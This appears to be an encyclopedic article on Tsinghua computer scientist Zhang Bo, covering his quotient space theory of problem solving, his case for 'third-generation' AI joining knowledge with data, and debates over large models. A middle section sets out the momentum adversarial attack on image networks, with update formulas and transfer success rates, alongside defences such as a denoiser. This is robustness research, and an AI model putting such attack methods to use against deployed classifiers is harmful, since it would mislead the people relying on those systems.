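# Zhang Bo on third-generation AI and the safety of large models

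## Zhang Bo's career and his early work on problem solving

Zhang Bo (张钹, born 1935) is a Chinese computer scientist, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He is one of the founders of artificial intelligence research in China. He first became known for a mathematical theory of problem solving that he developed with his brother Zhang Ling. He is now better known for arguing that people can neither explain nor trust AI built on data alone, and that a "third generation" of AI must combine data with knowledge. He is a different person from Zhang Yaqin (张亚勤), who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

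### Career

Zhang graduated from Tsinghua's department of automatic control in 1958 and has taught at the university ever since. In a talk that the journalist Zhang Liqing (2026) reports in *院士学长张钹返校，以AI哲思赋能附中育人新程*, Zhang Bo recalled that he and his brother Zhang Ling took up AI together in 1978, when few people thought it promising. He found control engineering too mature and wanted a field where nobody had yet done the basic work. In February 1980 he began a two-year stay in the United States as a visiting scholar at the University of Illinois, according to Tsinghua University's *Zhang, Bo* (2019). International calls cost too much, so the brothers worked out their ideas by airmail, and each exchange of letters took twenty days.

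According to Tsinghua University's *Bo ZHANG*, the Academy elected Zhang in 1995, and he received a National Natural Science Award, third class, the same year for the theory and application of hierarchical problem solving. He directed the State Key Laboratory of Intelligent Technology and Systems from 1990 to 1996. His work spanned more than one school of AI. He also published on neural networks during the 1990s, and his group later developed machine-learning methods for extracting information from web pages and retrieving images.

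Tsinghua opened its Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 28 June 2018 with Zhang as dean, according to Synced's *Tsinghua University Launches Institute For AI; Hires Google's Jeff Dean As Advisor* (2018) and Boynton's *Tsinghua Uni Founds AI Research Institute Lead by CAS Academician* (2018). Later sources differ on his title. "Dean" and "director" both translate the Chinese word 院长, but "honorary" marks a change of post. Tsinghua University's undated Chinese biography, *张钹院士简介*, calls him the current dean. The university's English page, *ZHANG Bo*, calls him director and lists an award from 2019, which suggests that he still ran the institute that year. By 2024 he was honorary director, the title given in Du's *How can China leverage its strengths in AI development?*, a CGTN video made when he was 89, and in an undated World Robot Conference speaker biography. He was therefore dean from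 June 2018 until some point between 2019 and 2024, and Tsinghua's pages do not narrow the date further.

### Solving a coarse problem first

When the Zhang brothers entered the field, most AI research was symbolic AI, which Zhang also calls knowledge-driven AI. People write down what they know as symbols and rules, and a program applies the rules to reach a conclusion. A medical program might include the rule that a fever with a stiff neck calls for a meningitis test. Anyone can follow such a program's reasoning line by line. But somebody has to write every rule, and people cannot express some of what they know, such as how to recognise a face, as rules.

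A symbolic program usually solves a problem by searching. It begins in a starting state and looks for a sequence of permitted steps that reaches the goal. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With three choices at each step, there are 3¹², or 531,441, sequences of twelve steps.

The brothers' remedy was a theory meant to give computers what Zhang considers one of the basic characteristics of human problem solving, "the ability to conceptualize the world at different granularities." A driver planning a trip across a country, for example, picks the motorways between cities first and looks at street maps only for the two ends. The brothers published the theory as a book, *Theory and Applications of Problem Solving*, in Chinese in 1990 and in English in 1992.

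Zhang and Zhang (2004) represent a problem as a triplet, usually written (X, f, T). X is the set of all states. The function f gives each state its attributes, such as cost or height. T is the structure, meaning the relations between states, such as which places on a map are joined by a road. To make a coarser version of the problem, one chooses an equivalence relation R on X, which is a rule for treating certain states as the same. R divides X into groups that do not overlap. The set of groups is the quotient set, [X], and a map p sends each state x to its group [x]. The attributes and structure must also be defined for the groups. On the road map, two groups count as neighbours if at least one road joins a place in one to a place in the other. The result, ([X], [f], [T]), is a quotient space of the original problem. Grouping the groups repeatedly gives a series of quotient spaces, each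 coarser than the last.

The stack is useful because of the falsity-preserving principle: if the coarse problem of getting from [A] to [B] has no solution, then neither does the original problem of getting from A to B. Zhang Ling and two co-authors prove this in a few lines in their chapter *The Property of Different Granule and Granular Methods Based on Quotient Space* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2015). Suppose the original problem has a solution. Then A and B lie in one connected set of states, C. The map p is continuous, so it keeps connected sets connected, and the image of C is therefore connected too. That image contains both [A] and [B], so the coarse problem also has a solution. If the coarse problem has no solution, then, the original cannot have one either, because merging states can add links between them but cannot remove any.

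The proof depends on T, which distinguishes quotient space theory from rough set theory, the theory closest to it. Rough set theory also groups states by equivalence relations, but it treats them as a set of points with no structure. *An Efficient and Adaptive Granular-ball Generation Method in Classification Problem* (2022) also notes that quotient space theory assumes topological relations between the elements, which rough set theory does not consider.

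A solution to the coarse problem guarantees one to the original only under a condition, and the simplest sufficient condition is that every group is internally connected. If one group contains both banks of a river with no bridge, the coarse map will show a route across that no car can drive. Grouping can also disrupt the order of states. If the states are steps in assembling a machine, and one group contains steps 1 and 3 but not step 2, then that group comes both before and after step 2 in the coarse version. Zhang and colleagues merge or split groups until the order is consistent.

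The coarse version saves work in two ways. The program can skip any region where the coarse version has no solution, and a coarse solution breaks a long search into short ones. If a coarse plan for the twelve-step problem supplies three landmarks, four stretches of three steps remain. Each stretch has 3³, or 27, possible sequences, which makes 108 for all four. If the coarse plan has four steps with three choices each, finding it means checking at most 81 more. The total is at most 189 sequences, instead of 531,441.

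### A route through ten nodes

Zhang and colleagues work through a small network of ten nodes, with links of capacity 10, 5, 3 or 1 between them. Links with higher capacity are better, and the length of a link is one divided by its capacity. The task is to get from node 5 to node 7.

The program first builds the stack. At each level it puts two nodes in the same group if a chain of sufficiently good links joins them.

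| Links that count | Groups | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | Each node alone | 10 |
| Capacity 10 | {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5}, {6, 9}, {7}, {8}, {10} | 7 |
| Capacity 5 or more | {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 9}, {7, 8, 10} | 3 |
| Capacity 3 or more | All ten nodes together | 1 |

The program then works from the coarsest level down. When links of capacity 3 or more count, nodes 5 and 7 share a group, so a route exists. One level finer, they are in different groups, {5, 6, 9} and {7, 8, 10}. The falsity-preserving principle therefore rules out any route from 5 to 7 made only of links of capacity 5 or more. The program determines this by comparing two group labels, without searching for a route.

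The route must therefore cross on a link of capacity 3, and two such links run directly between the groups, 5–8 and 6–7. If it crosses from 5 to 8, the program still has to get from 8 to 7 inside the second group, which it does through node 10 on links of capacity 5. If it crosses from 6 to 7, it only needs the link from 5 to 6, also of capacity 5. That gives two candidates:

- 5–8–10–7, with length 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/5, or about 0.73
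- 5–6–7, with length 1/5 + 1/3, or about 0.53

The shorter one, 5–6–7, is the best route in the network. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method, finds it too, but it spreads outward from the starting node and visits nodes 2, 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10 before reaching 7. The hierarchical program never has to search inside {1, 2, 3, 4}. It also never has to abandon a coarse route, because good links already join the nodes in each group, so the condition for carrying a coarse solution down always holds.

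### How much the method saves

Zhang, He and colleagues (2009) had presented the route-finding algorithm in a journal paper, and the 2015 chapter reports tests on artificial networks of 100 to 500 nodes. In random networks of 500 nodes, the hierarchical program found the routes in 12 seconds, against 1,002 seconds for Dijkstra's algorithm and 512 for Floyd's, another standard method. These results probably overstate the hierarchical program's advantage. Floyd's algorithm consists of three nested loops over the nodes, so doubling the nodes should multiply its running time by about eight. Between 200 and 400 nodes, however, its reported time rose by a factor of 50, and that of Dijkstra's algorithm by a factor of 67. Something other than the algorithms themselves, perhaps memory or the way they were programmed, must have slowed both of them down.

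The program also loses some accuracy in exchange for its speed. It always chooses high-capacity links over low-capacity ones, so it will take a chain of four links of capacity 10, with a total length of 0.4, even where a single link of capacity 3 has a length of only 0.33. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the routes are generally only nearly optimal. They say that more than 90 percent are truly the shortest, which fits most of their results, but in one type of network, with 300 nodes, the share was 85.9 percent.

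Coarse-to-fine planning already existed when the brothers began. In the United States, Sacerdoti's *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (1974) had described ABSTRIPS, a program that solved a problem in outline and then added finer and finer detail. Knoblock later showed in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* that, under certain assumptions, a hierarchy can reduce the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution. The Zhangs contributed a general mathematical account of how a problem's structure changes when the problem is made coarser, and which conclusions still hold.

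Bacchus and Yang, in *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving*, point out that the predictions of exponential savings assume that a program can always refine an abstract solution into a concrete one. When it can't, the program may have to try many abstract solutions before one works, which reduces the savings. Quotient space theory has the same weakness, since it guarantees that an abstract solution can be refined only under certain conditions. In the route example, the groups could be chosen to satisfy the condition, but in a less tidy problem somebody has to find such groups first, which takes knowledge of the problem.

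Researchers have long used the theory in granular computing, the field that studies how to process information at several levels of detail. The brothers also applied it to robots. One can plan a robot's movement by treating the whole machine as a single point in a space of possible positions, but geometric methods of doing so have to handle every detail of the surroundings throughout. In *The Topological Model of Motion Planning*, part of their later book *Quotient Space Based Problem Solving*, they propose working at several levels of detail instead. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Review of Multi-granularity Data Analysis Methods Based on Granular Computing*, list later uses in image segmentation, network flow and recommendation systems, nearly all by researchers in China. They also raise two questions that the theory has not settled: how to tell beforehand whether the method will help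 when neither principle yields a useful link between the coarse and fine versions, and whether a coarser version always makes computation faster. In other fields, they note, greater speed usually means less precision.

### From rules to large models

Quotient space theory belongs to the period when people supplied the structure of a problem and machines did the searching. Data-driven AI, Zhang's second generation, mainly uses neural networks, which are programs made up of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products and passes a result to the next layer. During training, the program compares the network's output with the right answer for many examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error, so nobody has to write rules for the task. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, succeeded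 at tasks such as recognising faces and speech, where written rules had done badly. But what such a network has learned is spread over millions of weights or more, and inspecting them does not reveal a line of reasoning like the one in a symbolic program. Zhang calls this "black-box" learning.

A large model (大模型) is a very large neural network trained on broad data. The best-known kind, the large language model, learns from enormous amounts of text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions. Earlier networks mostly did the one job they were trained for, while a single large model can translate, write programs and answer questions on almost any subject. Its workings are no easier to interpret than those of a smaller network. Zhang Liqing reports that in the September 2026 talk, Zhang Bo described large models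 as a combination of knowledge and data, rather than simply as data-driven AI.

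## The case for joining knowledge with data

Zhang made his fullest argument for a third generation of AI in *Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence*, a 2020 review for the seventieth anniversary of the journal *Science China*. He and his Tsinghua colleagues Zhu Jun and Su Hang argue that symbolic AI and data-driven AI each imitate only one side of the human mind.

Symbolic AI used knowledge, algorithms and computing power. One example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its knowledge came from 700,000 games between masters, and its engineers adjusted 6,000 parameters while masters played against it. Data-driven AI used data, algorithms and computing power. AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from board positions and ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. The division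 is a matter of emphasis, since Deep Blue's engineers extracted much of its knowledge from data, and AlphaGo also searched through possible moves. Third-generation AI would use knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power.

Symbolic reasoning is easy to follow because symbols combine into expressions that can be understood from their parts. But Zhang and colleagues admit that symbolic programs have solved only well-structured problems with complete information, and they compare building a usable store of common sense to the Manhattan Project. Data-driven AI avoids that labour, but it can fail in ways that are hard to predict.

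### A mountain that became a dog

The team's main example of such a failure comes from its own laboratory. Inception v3, an image-recognition network, correctly identified a photograph of the Alps with 94.39 percent confidence. The researchers then changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and the network labelled the new picture a dog with 99.99 percent confidence. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

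Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, explain the method. The attacker starts with a picture x and looks for a similar picture x* that the network gets wrong. The condition ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε keeps the change small: no pixel value may move by more than ε. Where training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error, J, the attack adjusts the pixels to increase it. It takes T small steps, each with two calculations:

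gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (ε/T) · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The gradient ∇J shows which way to change each pixel to increase the error. The first formula adds this gradient to a running total of earlier gradients, which fade at a rate set by μ. The second moves each pixel by ε/T in the direction of that total. The attack on the Alps photograph took ten steps.

The running total, or momentum, makes the attack more likely to work on networks that the attacker cannot inspect. Pictures designed to fool Inception v3 also fooled another network, Inception v4, 48.8 percent of the time, compared with 22.8 percent for the same step-by-step attack without momentum. Three networks trained on adversarial examples resisted better, but the attack still fooled them between 7.8 and 15.2 percent of the time.

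The team's other example is neuron 147 in a late layer of VGG-16, another image network. In ordinary photographs it responded most strongly to birds' heads, so it looked like a bird detector. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* with 500,000 adversarial images, ten versions of each of 50,000 photographs. Each version was designed to make the networks produce one of the ten labels they had considered least likely. In these images, the neuron responded to various other objects, including people, a beer bottle and horses, and failed to respond to birds.

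Zhang and colleagues conclude that the neuron had learned a recurring image fragment, which does not correspond to any stable idea of a bird. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because most of the unrelated objects appeared in pictures that the researchers had altered so that the network would call them birds. Such an attack has to change activity inside the network to succeed, so a "bird" neuron's response is not very surprising. The experiment shows that the neuron's connection with birds breaks down under attack, but not that an ordinary photograph of a beer bottle would activate it.

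### Three assumptions about data

To explain these failures, the team goes back to the theory of learning. A network with weights θ computes a function f_θ from an input x, such as a picture, to an output, such as a label. Training looks for the function with the lowest average error on the data D:

f* = arg min E_D[l(f_θ(x), y)]

Here y is the correct label and l measures the error on one example. Zhang and colleagues list three assumptions under which f* converges to the true relation between pictures and labels:

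- **Independence:** the choice of error measure and of network design does not depend on the data.
- **Large capacity:** the number of examples grows without limit.
- **Completeness:** the examples are complete and contain no noise.

Real data break these assumptions. Pictures can be blurry or mislabeled, and no collection shows every dog in every pose and light. The designer then has to match the network's complexity to the data. A network that is too simple misses the pattern, while one that is too complex also learns the noise. Standard corrections reduce how much noise a network learns, but they cannot make up for poor data.

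This explains why a network trained only on dogs on grass might fail on a dog in snow, but it is less convincing for the Alps photograph. The formula concerns average error, whereas an attacker picks a single input of a kind that cameras almost never produce. By 2015 the best network made errors on 3.57 percent of images in a standard test, compared with 5.1 percent for people, yet networks of that period were still easy to attack. More ordinary photographs would include very few like the altered one.

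The team's other explanation fits the attack better. A neural network represents each picture as a vector, a list of numbers, and these vectors make up its feature space. People think about the same picture in semantic space, with concepts such as "dog" and "tail". A small change in pixels can move the vector a long way in feature space without changing which concepts a person would apply to the picture. Zhang and colleagues regard the gap between the two spaces as the central obstacle to explainability and propose three designs for bridging it.

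### Turning features into symbols

The dual-space model keeps both spaces and links them. Vectors handle perception and symbols handle reasoning, a division that the team takes from the brain. A photograph of a dog on a sofa would go through it roughly as follows:

1. A neural network converts the pixels into vectors.
2. The system finds parts that mean something to people, such as a head, legs and a tail.
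3. It combines the parts into the symbol "dog". The team calls this move from vectors to symbols "raising".
4. A reasoning program applies what it knows about dogs, for instance that they are animals and need food.
5. Knowledge guides perception in return. If the system has found a head and a tail but no legs, it can check whether a cushion hides them.

An attacker would then have to make the system detect a head, legs and a tail, plausibly arranged, in an image of the Alps, which should be harder than changing one label. The attack would still be possible, because the system would rely on neural networks to find the parts, and an attacker could target those networks.

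The model also addresses the symbol grounding problem. In a purely symbolic program, the symbol "dog" has meaning only for the programmer. Zhang and colleagues want the machine to form the concept from its own perception, so that the symbol has a meaning within the system. They think looking and listening will not be enough for it to learn concepts such as eating and sleeping, and that it would also need reinforcement learning, in which it acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour. They note that this works best in games with clear rules and plenty of easily obtained data, and much less well when information is incomplete.

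Parts of the model existed in 2020. For reasoning, the team points to Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson drew on text equivalent to 200 million printed pages, produced about 100 candidate answers to a question and ranked them by the evidence for each. For perception, the team had built a six-layer network with a penalty that favoured using few neurons at a time. After training on simple pictures, some of its output neurons responded to the outlines of whole faces, cars, elephants or birds. But the network could not separate an object into parts and smaller parts, so the step from vectors to a head, legs and a tail, on which the rest of the model depends, remained unsolved.

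### Turning words into vectors

The single-space model works in the opposite direction. It converts words and other knowledge into vectors and does all the processing there, where computers are fast and the mathematics of deep learning applies. One method, skip-gram, learns a vector for each word by predicting the words near it:

p(c | w) = exp(v_c · v_w) / Σ exp(v_c′ · v_w)

This formula gives the probability that word c appears near word w. The vectors v_c and v_w represent the two words, and their product is larger when they point in similar directions. The sum runs over all possible neighbouring words c′. "Dog" and "puppy" tend to occur near "bark" and "lead", so training gives them similar vectors. Zhang and colleagues call the result a quasi-semantic space because these vectors carry some meaning.

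Suppose someone shows this system the photograph of the dog and asks which animal it is. One network turns the picture into a vector and another does the same for the question. The system merges the two vectors, compares the result with the vectors for "dog", "cat" and "horse", and picks the closest. It never produces a chain of symbols that a person could check. Merging the vectors is also difficult, because words lose much of their meaning when they become vectors, and vectors from pictures usually contain little meaning.

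The team tried this approach on textbook questions that combine a picture with a passage of text. One question asked whether one, two or three types of layer lie beneath the continental crust. The program picked out keywords such as "crust" and "layers", used them to find the relevant regions of the diagram, merged the vectors and chose "two". The team reports that the program did only slightly better than guessing on multiple-choice questions of this kind. Later models do far better.

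### Joining the two designs

The triple-space model puts the quasi-semantic space between feature space and the symbols. The dog photograph would first become a feature vector. Raising would move this vector into the quasi-semantic space, close to the word vector for "dog", and abstraction would turn it into the symbol "dog", which the system could use for reasoning. Knowledge would move in the opposite direction. Embedding would turn a statement such as "dogs have tails" into vectors, and projection would carry these down to feature space, where they could help the system find the tail.

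Zhang and colleagues recommend pursuing both the dual-space and single-space models and combining them to spread risk. The dual-space model imitates a brain that scientists barely understand, and nobody knows to what extent improved algorithms can fix the flaws of deep learning in the single-space model. Zhang and colleagues give a diagram of the combined model but no algorithm or experiment for it, so it is better read as a research plan than as a working design.

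### Explainability as part of training

There are two ways to make a network explainable. Researchers can examine a finished network, or they can train one whose internal features already mean something. The team had tried the first with CNNVis, a tool for displaying what happens inside an image network, and with a method for finding the smallest part of a network that gives almost the same output as the whole. But Zhang and colleagues concede that an explanation imposed on a finished network may not match how it really works. Their alternative changes the training objective:

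L(x, y, s) = −log p(y | x, h) + λL_I(φ(x), s)

The first term is the ordinary loss, which is small when the network gives the correct output y a high probability. The paper does not define h, which presumably stands for the network's internal state. The second term is for explainability. The network's features for the input x are φ(x), and s describes the same input in human terms. L_I measures how badly the features match the description, and λ sets how much the mismatch counts.

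The team developed this for a program that captions videos, described in *Improving Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Semantic Information* (2017). An algorithm first sorted the words in the videos' text descriptions into 100 topics. A function then predicted each video's topics from the network's features, and L_I measured the distance between the predicted topics and those in the text.

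Suppose the text for a video of a dog in a park scores 0.7 for "animals" and 0.3 for "outdoors", while the network's features give 0.4 and 0.7. The differences are 0.3 and 0.4, so the distance is 0.5. If the network gives the right caption a probability of 0.8, the ordinary loss is 0.22. With λ at 0.1, the explainability term adds 0.05, for a total of 0.27. Training can reduce the total by improving the caption or by bringing the features closer to the topics. If training succeeds, a person can trace the word "dog" in the caption back to features associated with animals.

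Making the network more explainable can worsen its captions, because a larger λ pushes it to match the topics even where other features would work better. If the function that predicts the topics is very flexible, it may find them in almost any set of features, and the neurons themselves will be no easier to interpret. The 2017 paper describes the choice of function as a trade-off between interpretability and performance. A hundred topics is also a coarse vocabulary, which may distinguish animals from cooking but not a dog from a wolf.

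### Prior knowledge in Bayesian learning

Bayesian learning offers a more general way to bring in knowledge. It begins with several hypotheses, gives each a probability before any data arrive, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

p(hᵢ | d) = α p(d | hᵢ) p(hᵢ)

The prior, p(hᵢ), is the probability of hypothesis hᵢ before seeing the data. The likelihood, p(d | hᵢ), is the probability of the data d if hᵢ is true. The constant α makes the final probabilities add up to one.

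Suppose a blurred photograph from a city park shows a grey animal with pointed ears. The probability of such a picture might be 0.1 if the animal is a dog and 0.8 if it is a wolf. A system that used only the picture would choose the wolf. But wolves are very rare in city parks, so the prior probabilities might be 0.99 for a dog and 0.01 for a wolf. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the picture gives 0.099 for the dog and 0.008 for the wolf, and dividing each by their sum gives final probabilities of about 0.93 and 0.07.

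The system can then make predictions by weighing all the hypotheses together:

p(X | d) = Σ p(X | hᵢ) p(hᵢ | d)

If 60 percent of dogs and no wolves wear collars, the probability that this animal has one is 0.6 × 0.93, or about 0.56, which accounts for the remaining doubt about its species. A system of this kind should be less likely to give a wrong answer with 99.99 percent confidence, though it still can if its priors or likelihoods are badly wrong.

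In a neural network, every possible setting of the weights is a hypothesis, so the full sum is impractical to compute and researchers have to approximate it. Facts such as "dogs have four legs" are also hard to express as a probability for millions of weights. Zhang and colleagues describe their own method, regularised Bayesian inference, which instead puts conditions on the final probabilities. These conditions can include logical rules.

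Taking negative logarithms turns the product in Bayes' rule into a sum, with one term for how well a hypothesis fits the data and another for prior knowledge. The explainability objective has the same form, with the human topics in place of the prior.

### Defences that did not last

The team had its clearest practical success with a denoiser, a program that cleans a picture before the network classifies it. Ordinary denoisers work badly against adversarial examples because small disturbances left after cleaning grow as they pass through the network's layers. The team's denoiser estimates the harmful noise and subtracts it, and was trained to make the upper layers respond to the cleaned picture as they would to the undisturbed original. The denoiser won the defence contest at the 2017 NIPS conference, a major machine-learning meeting, and another competition in Las Vegas in 2018. Dong and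 colleagues report that their momentum method also won both of the 2017 attack contests.

Another defence trained several networks together to agree on the correct label and disagree about the wrong ones, so that one altered picture would be less likely to fool them all in the same way. But Zhang and colleagues concede that most defences rely on trial and error and that new attacks have quickly broken many of them, though they do not say whether their own defences were among those broken.

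They blame this on deep learning itself, which in their view only fits functions and lacks human-like understanding, and conclude that robustness will require knowledge as well as data. Their experiments do not test that conclusion directly. The prize-winning denoiser learned to repair pictures from data and contained no symbols or written rules. The team did use human knowledge in other systems, but to improve explanations or answer questions. They report no case in which adding such knowledge defeated an adversarial attack, so the link between knowledge and robustness remains a plausible hypothesis.

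### The origin of the idea and DARPA's three waves

Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, gives the earliest date for the idea. Tang (2020) writes in *On the next decade of artificial intelligence* that Zhang had an early form of it in 2015 and presented the full framework publicly at the end of 2018. The 2015 date rests on this later account by a colleague. In 2017, Zhang published an article on AI after deep learning, which the 2020 paper cites for the gap between feature space and semantic space. The three authors published an English version of their paper, *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence* (2023), three years after the Chinese one.

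DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, was describing three "waves" of AI in the same period. Its director, Arati Prabhakar, discussed the limits of AI at the Atlantic Council on 2 May 2016, according to Route Fifty's *DARPA director clear-eyed and cautious on AI* (2016). ExecutiveGov quotes her there on the "second wave". By September an AI researcher had heard John Launchbury, who ran DARPA's information office, present all three waves and had summarised them in a blog post, *three waves of ai* (2016).

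| | Zhang's generations | DARPA's waves |
|---|---|---|
| First | Symbolic AI, driven by knowledge | Handcrafted knowledge |
| Second | Neural networks, driven by data | Statistical learning |
| Third | Knowledge and data together | Contextual adaptation |
| Main aim of the third | Explainable and robust AI | Systems that explain their decisions and adapt to new situations |

These dates do not show that either side borrowed from the other, and the 2020 paper does not cite DARPA's scheme. Elsewhere in China, Zhuang, Wu and Chen (2017) of Zhejiang University made a similar proposal in *Challenges and opportunities*. They called it "AI 2.0" and proposed combining data with human common sense to make AI more explainable and robust. Several groups probably reacted independently to the same weaknesses in deep learning.

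Launchbury used much the same evidence as Zhang. In Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he describes a picture of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon with 99 percent confidence after an invisible change. He also says the first two waves of AI need to come together. In his view, a better system would explain that it had recognised a cat by its ears, paws and fur, and would need far fewer examples. A program with a model of how a hand moves when writing could learn a character from one or two samples, whereas a standard network needs 50,000 or more.

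DARPA mostly described the abilities it wanted and left the methods open. In September 2018 it announced more than $2 billion for new and existing programmes to pursue those abilities (DARPA, 2018). Zhang and his co-authors were more specific about the mechanism, which is to move between vectors and symbols. Launchbury expects third-wave systems to build their own explanatory models over time, while Zhang and his co-authors also want to supply knowledge that people have already written down. They also allow that deep learning could itself move towards the third generation if improvements made it explainable and robust.

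## Whether large models confirm or overtake the framework

Zhang and his colleagues published their 2020 paper just as networks trained on text were becoming much larger. OpenAI released GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, in June of that year, and ChatGPT in November 2022. It gave neither one a store of written rules or a symbolic reasoning program. Zhang holds that such models still confirm his thesis, because the text they learn from is human knowledge. The opposite view is that they made his programme unnecessary.

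### Text as knowledge

In *大模型与生成式人工智能将带来三大变革*, Xu Jinghui (2023) reports a speech that Zhang gave in Shanghai in July 2023. Zhang attributed ChatGPT's success to three advances: word embedding, training by next-word prediction, and the transformer. The transformer, the network design behind large models, uses a mechanism called attention to relate the words of a passage to one another. Zhang said that with these advances, machines process text as knowledge and no longer as data.

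Attention overcomes a weakness of the older word vectors. Skip-gram gives "apple" a single vector, whether the word means the fruit or the company, an example that Tang Jie (2023) uses in his slides *大模型时代的认知智能*. A transformer computes a new vector for the word in every sentence:

zᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here vⱼ is the contribution from word j, and the weight aᵢⱼ sets how much of it goes into the vector for word i. The weight is large when the vector qᵢ, computed from word i, points the same way as kⱼ, computed from word j. Both vectors have d entries, and the sum in the denominator makes the weights add up to one. In "she bought a phone from Apple", a large contribution from "phone" moves the vector for "Apple" towards the company meaning.

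Of the designs in the 2020 paper, large models most resemble the single-space model, which does all its processing with vectors. The team had worried that words lose much of their meaning when converted to vectors, but attention recovers a good deal of it. Zhang can therefore fairly say that his options included the one that succeeded, though he did not prefer it to the others.

Other researchers in China also think that models learn about the world from text. Yuan Yulin (2025), in *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么？*, examines sentences containing the words "table" and "hungry". Yuan argues that a model can learn from such sentences how people deal with objects and sensations, and can build an approximate model of the world. At a Tsinghua summit in January 2026, Tang compared early large models to children who memorise books first and learn to reason later, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese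 AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

Zhang's use of "knowledge" has widened. In 2020 it mostly meant what people supplied in addition to the training data, such as logical rules, prior probabilities or a list of topics. By 2023 it included the training text itself. On that definition, any model that learns from human writing combines knowledge with data. Its success then confirms the thesis whatever happens inside the model, and it is hard to think of a result that would count against it.

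The wider definition also weakens the original argument. Zhang wanted to add knowledge because he expected it to make AI explainable and robust. If large models already have that knowledge, they should be both, but by his own account they are neither. He could reply that the combination has only begun. Zhang Liqing reports that in September 2026 Zhang Bo described the third generation as joining knowledge and data to reach real understanding, and large models could be an early and incomplete example of that. But in that case text alone was not enough, and he still has to specify what else is missing.

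### The school song

Zhang's favourite example of a model's errors is the Tsinghua school song. About a year before the 2023 speech, he asked an early version of ChatGPT for the lyrics, and it made them up. He typed in the correct words, but when he asked again several times later, it still made them up. He concluded from using the system that it inevitably makes mistakes, that its answers change greatly with the wording of the request, and that it is hard to correct because it does not detect its own errors.

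Much of this comes from how these models work. Training rewards predicting a likely next word, and for a song that appears only rarely in the training data, the model rates many wrong words as likely. A user's correction becomes part of that conversation but does not change the model's weights, so the next conversation starts without it. Developers can have a model look up the lyrics before it answers (retrieval-augmented generation), but it may still look in the wrong place or misread what it finds.

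Zhang's remedy in 2023 was to work out how the models operate internally, since even their developers could not explain where their abilities came from. In *对大语言模型之经验论前提的反思*, Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University, argues that the problem is more basic. Xu sees word vectors as a technical continuation of David Hume's empiricism, and argues that models built on them lack imagination and cannot really think about what might have been. If Xu is right, understanding how the network works will explain why models hallucinate but will not stop them from doing so.

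### Action and computing power

By October 2024 Zhang was arguing that AI had to move from saying things to doing them. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *AI's Next Leap* (2024) presents his case for embodied AI, which gives a system a body, such as a robot's, to act through. In September 2026 he said that large language models "can talk but not act", and described two ways forward. Researchers can train one model on language, vision and action together, or they can first use video to build a model of how the world behaves, then add language and action. He also warned that investment was likely to create a bubble, and told his audience not to settle for robots that turn somersaults.

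His remark is truer of kitchens and factories than of computers. At the January summit, Yang Zhilin, founder of the Chinese company Moonshot, described a model that could carry out two or three hundred steps with software tools. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reports that executives there wanted the industry to turn from chatbots to agents of this kind. Zhang himself said in closing the summit that AI had already reached the stage of acting on people's behalf.

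In the 2024 CGTN video, he also discusses how China can advance when it is short of computing power. Du introduces the question with the four ingredients of Zhang's third generation, which suggest that a country lacking one can try to make more of the other three. The shortage is severe. Lin Junyang, who leads the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, told the summit that the United States might have ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China, and that serving customers alone used most of what Chinese companies had.

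So far the documented efficiency gains have come mainly from algorithms. Yang said that a new training method had doubled what Moonshot's models learned from a given amount of text, and that a more efficient form of attention ran six to ten times faster. Neither involves adding written knowledge. Some of the waste comes from idle capacity. Li Guojie (2025), in *Historic breakthroughs and great challenges in intelligent computing technology*, puts the typical utilisation of computing centres that mainly serve companies at only 10 to 15 percent.

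### The case for scale

The disagreement is much older than large models. Song Jing and Chen Cun (2025) report in *WAIC2025* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described two rival views of intelligence in Shanghai in July 2025, one based on reasoning with symbols and the other on learning in networks. Zhang wants to combine the two, while many supporters of the second think that learning is enough.

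Li Guojie, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, cites their best-known argument, Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, observed that researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs and then saw progress stall, while the breakthroughs came from search and learning on increasingly powerful computers. Guo Guichun and Liang Dezhu add in *大语言模型对认知范式的重构* that systems of written rules cannot handle ordinary language because the combinations multiply too fast.

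Kaplan and colleagues gave the argument numbers in *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020). They found that the error in predicting the next word, L, falls steadily as the number of weights, N, grows:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a constant. The formula applies when the model has enough data and training. Making a model ten times larger multiplies its error by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a reduction of 16 percent. Even a small gain in prediction can bring a large gain in what a model can do. Tang's slides compare two of his laboratory's models on the price of five pounds of watermelon at ten yuan a pound. The model with 10 billion weights answered 30 yuan, and the one with 130 billion correctly worked out 50.

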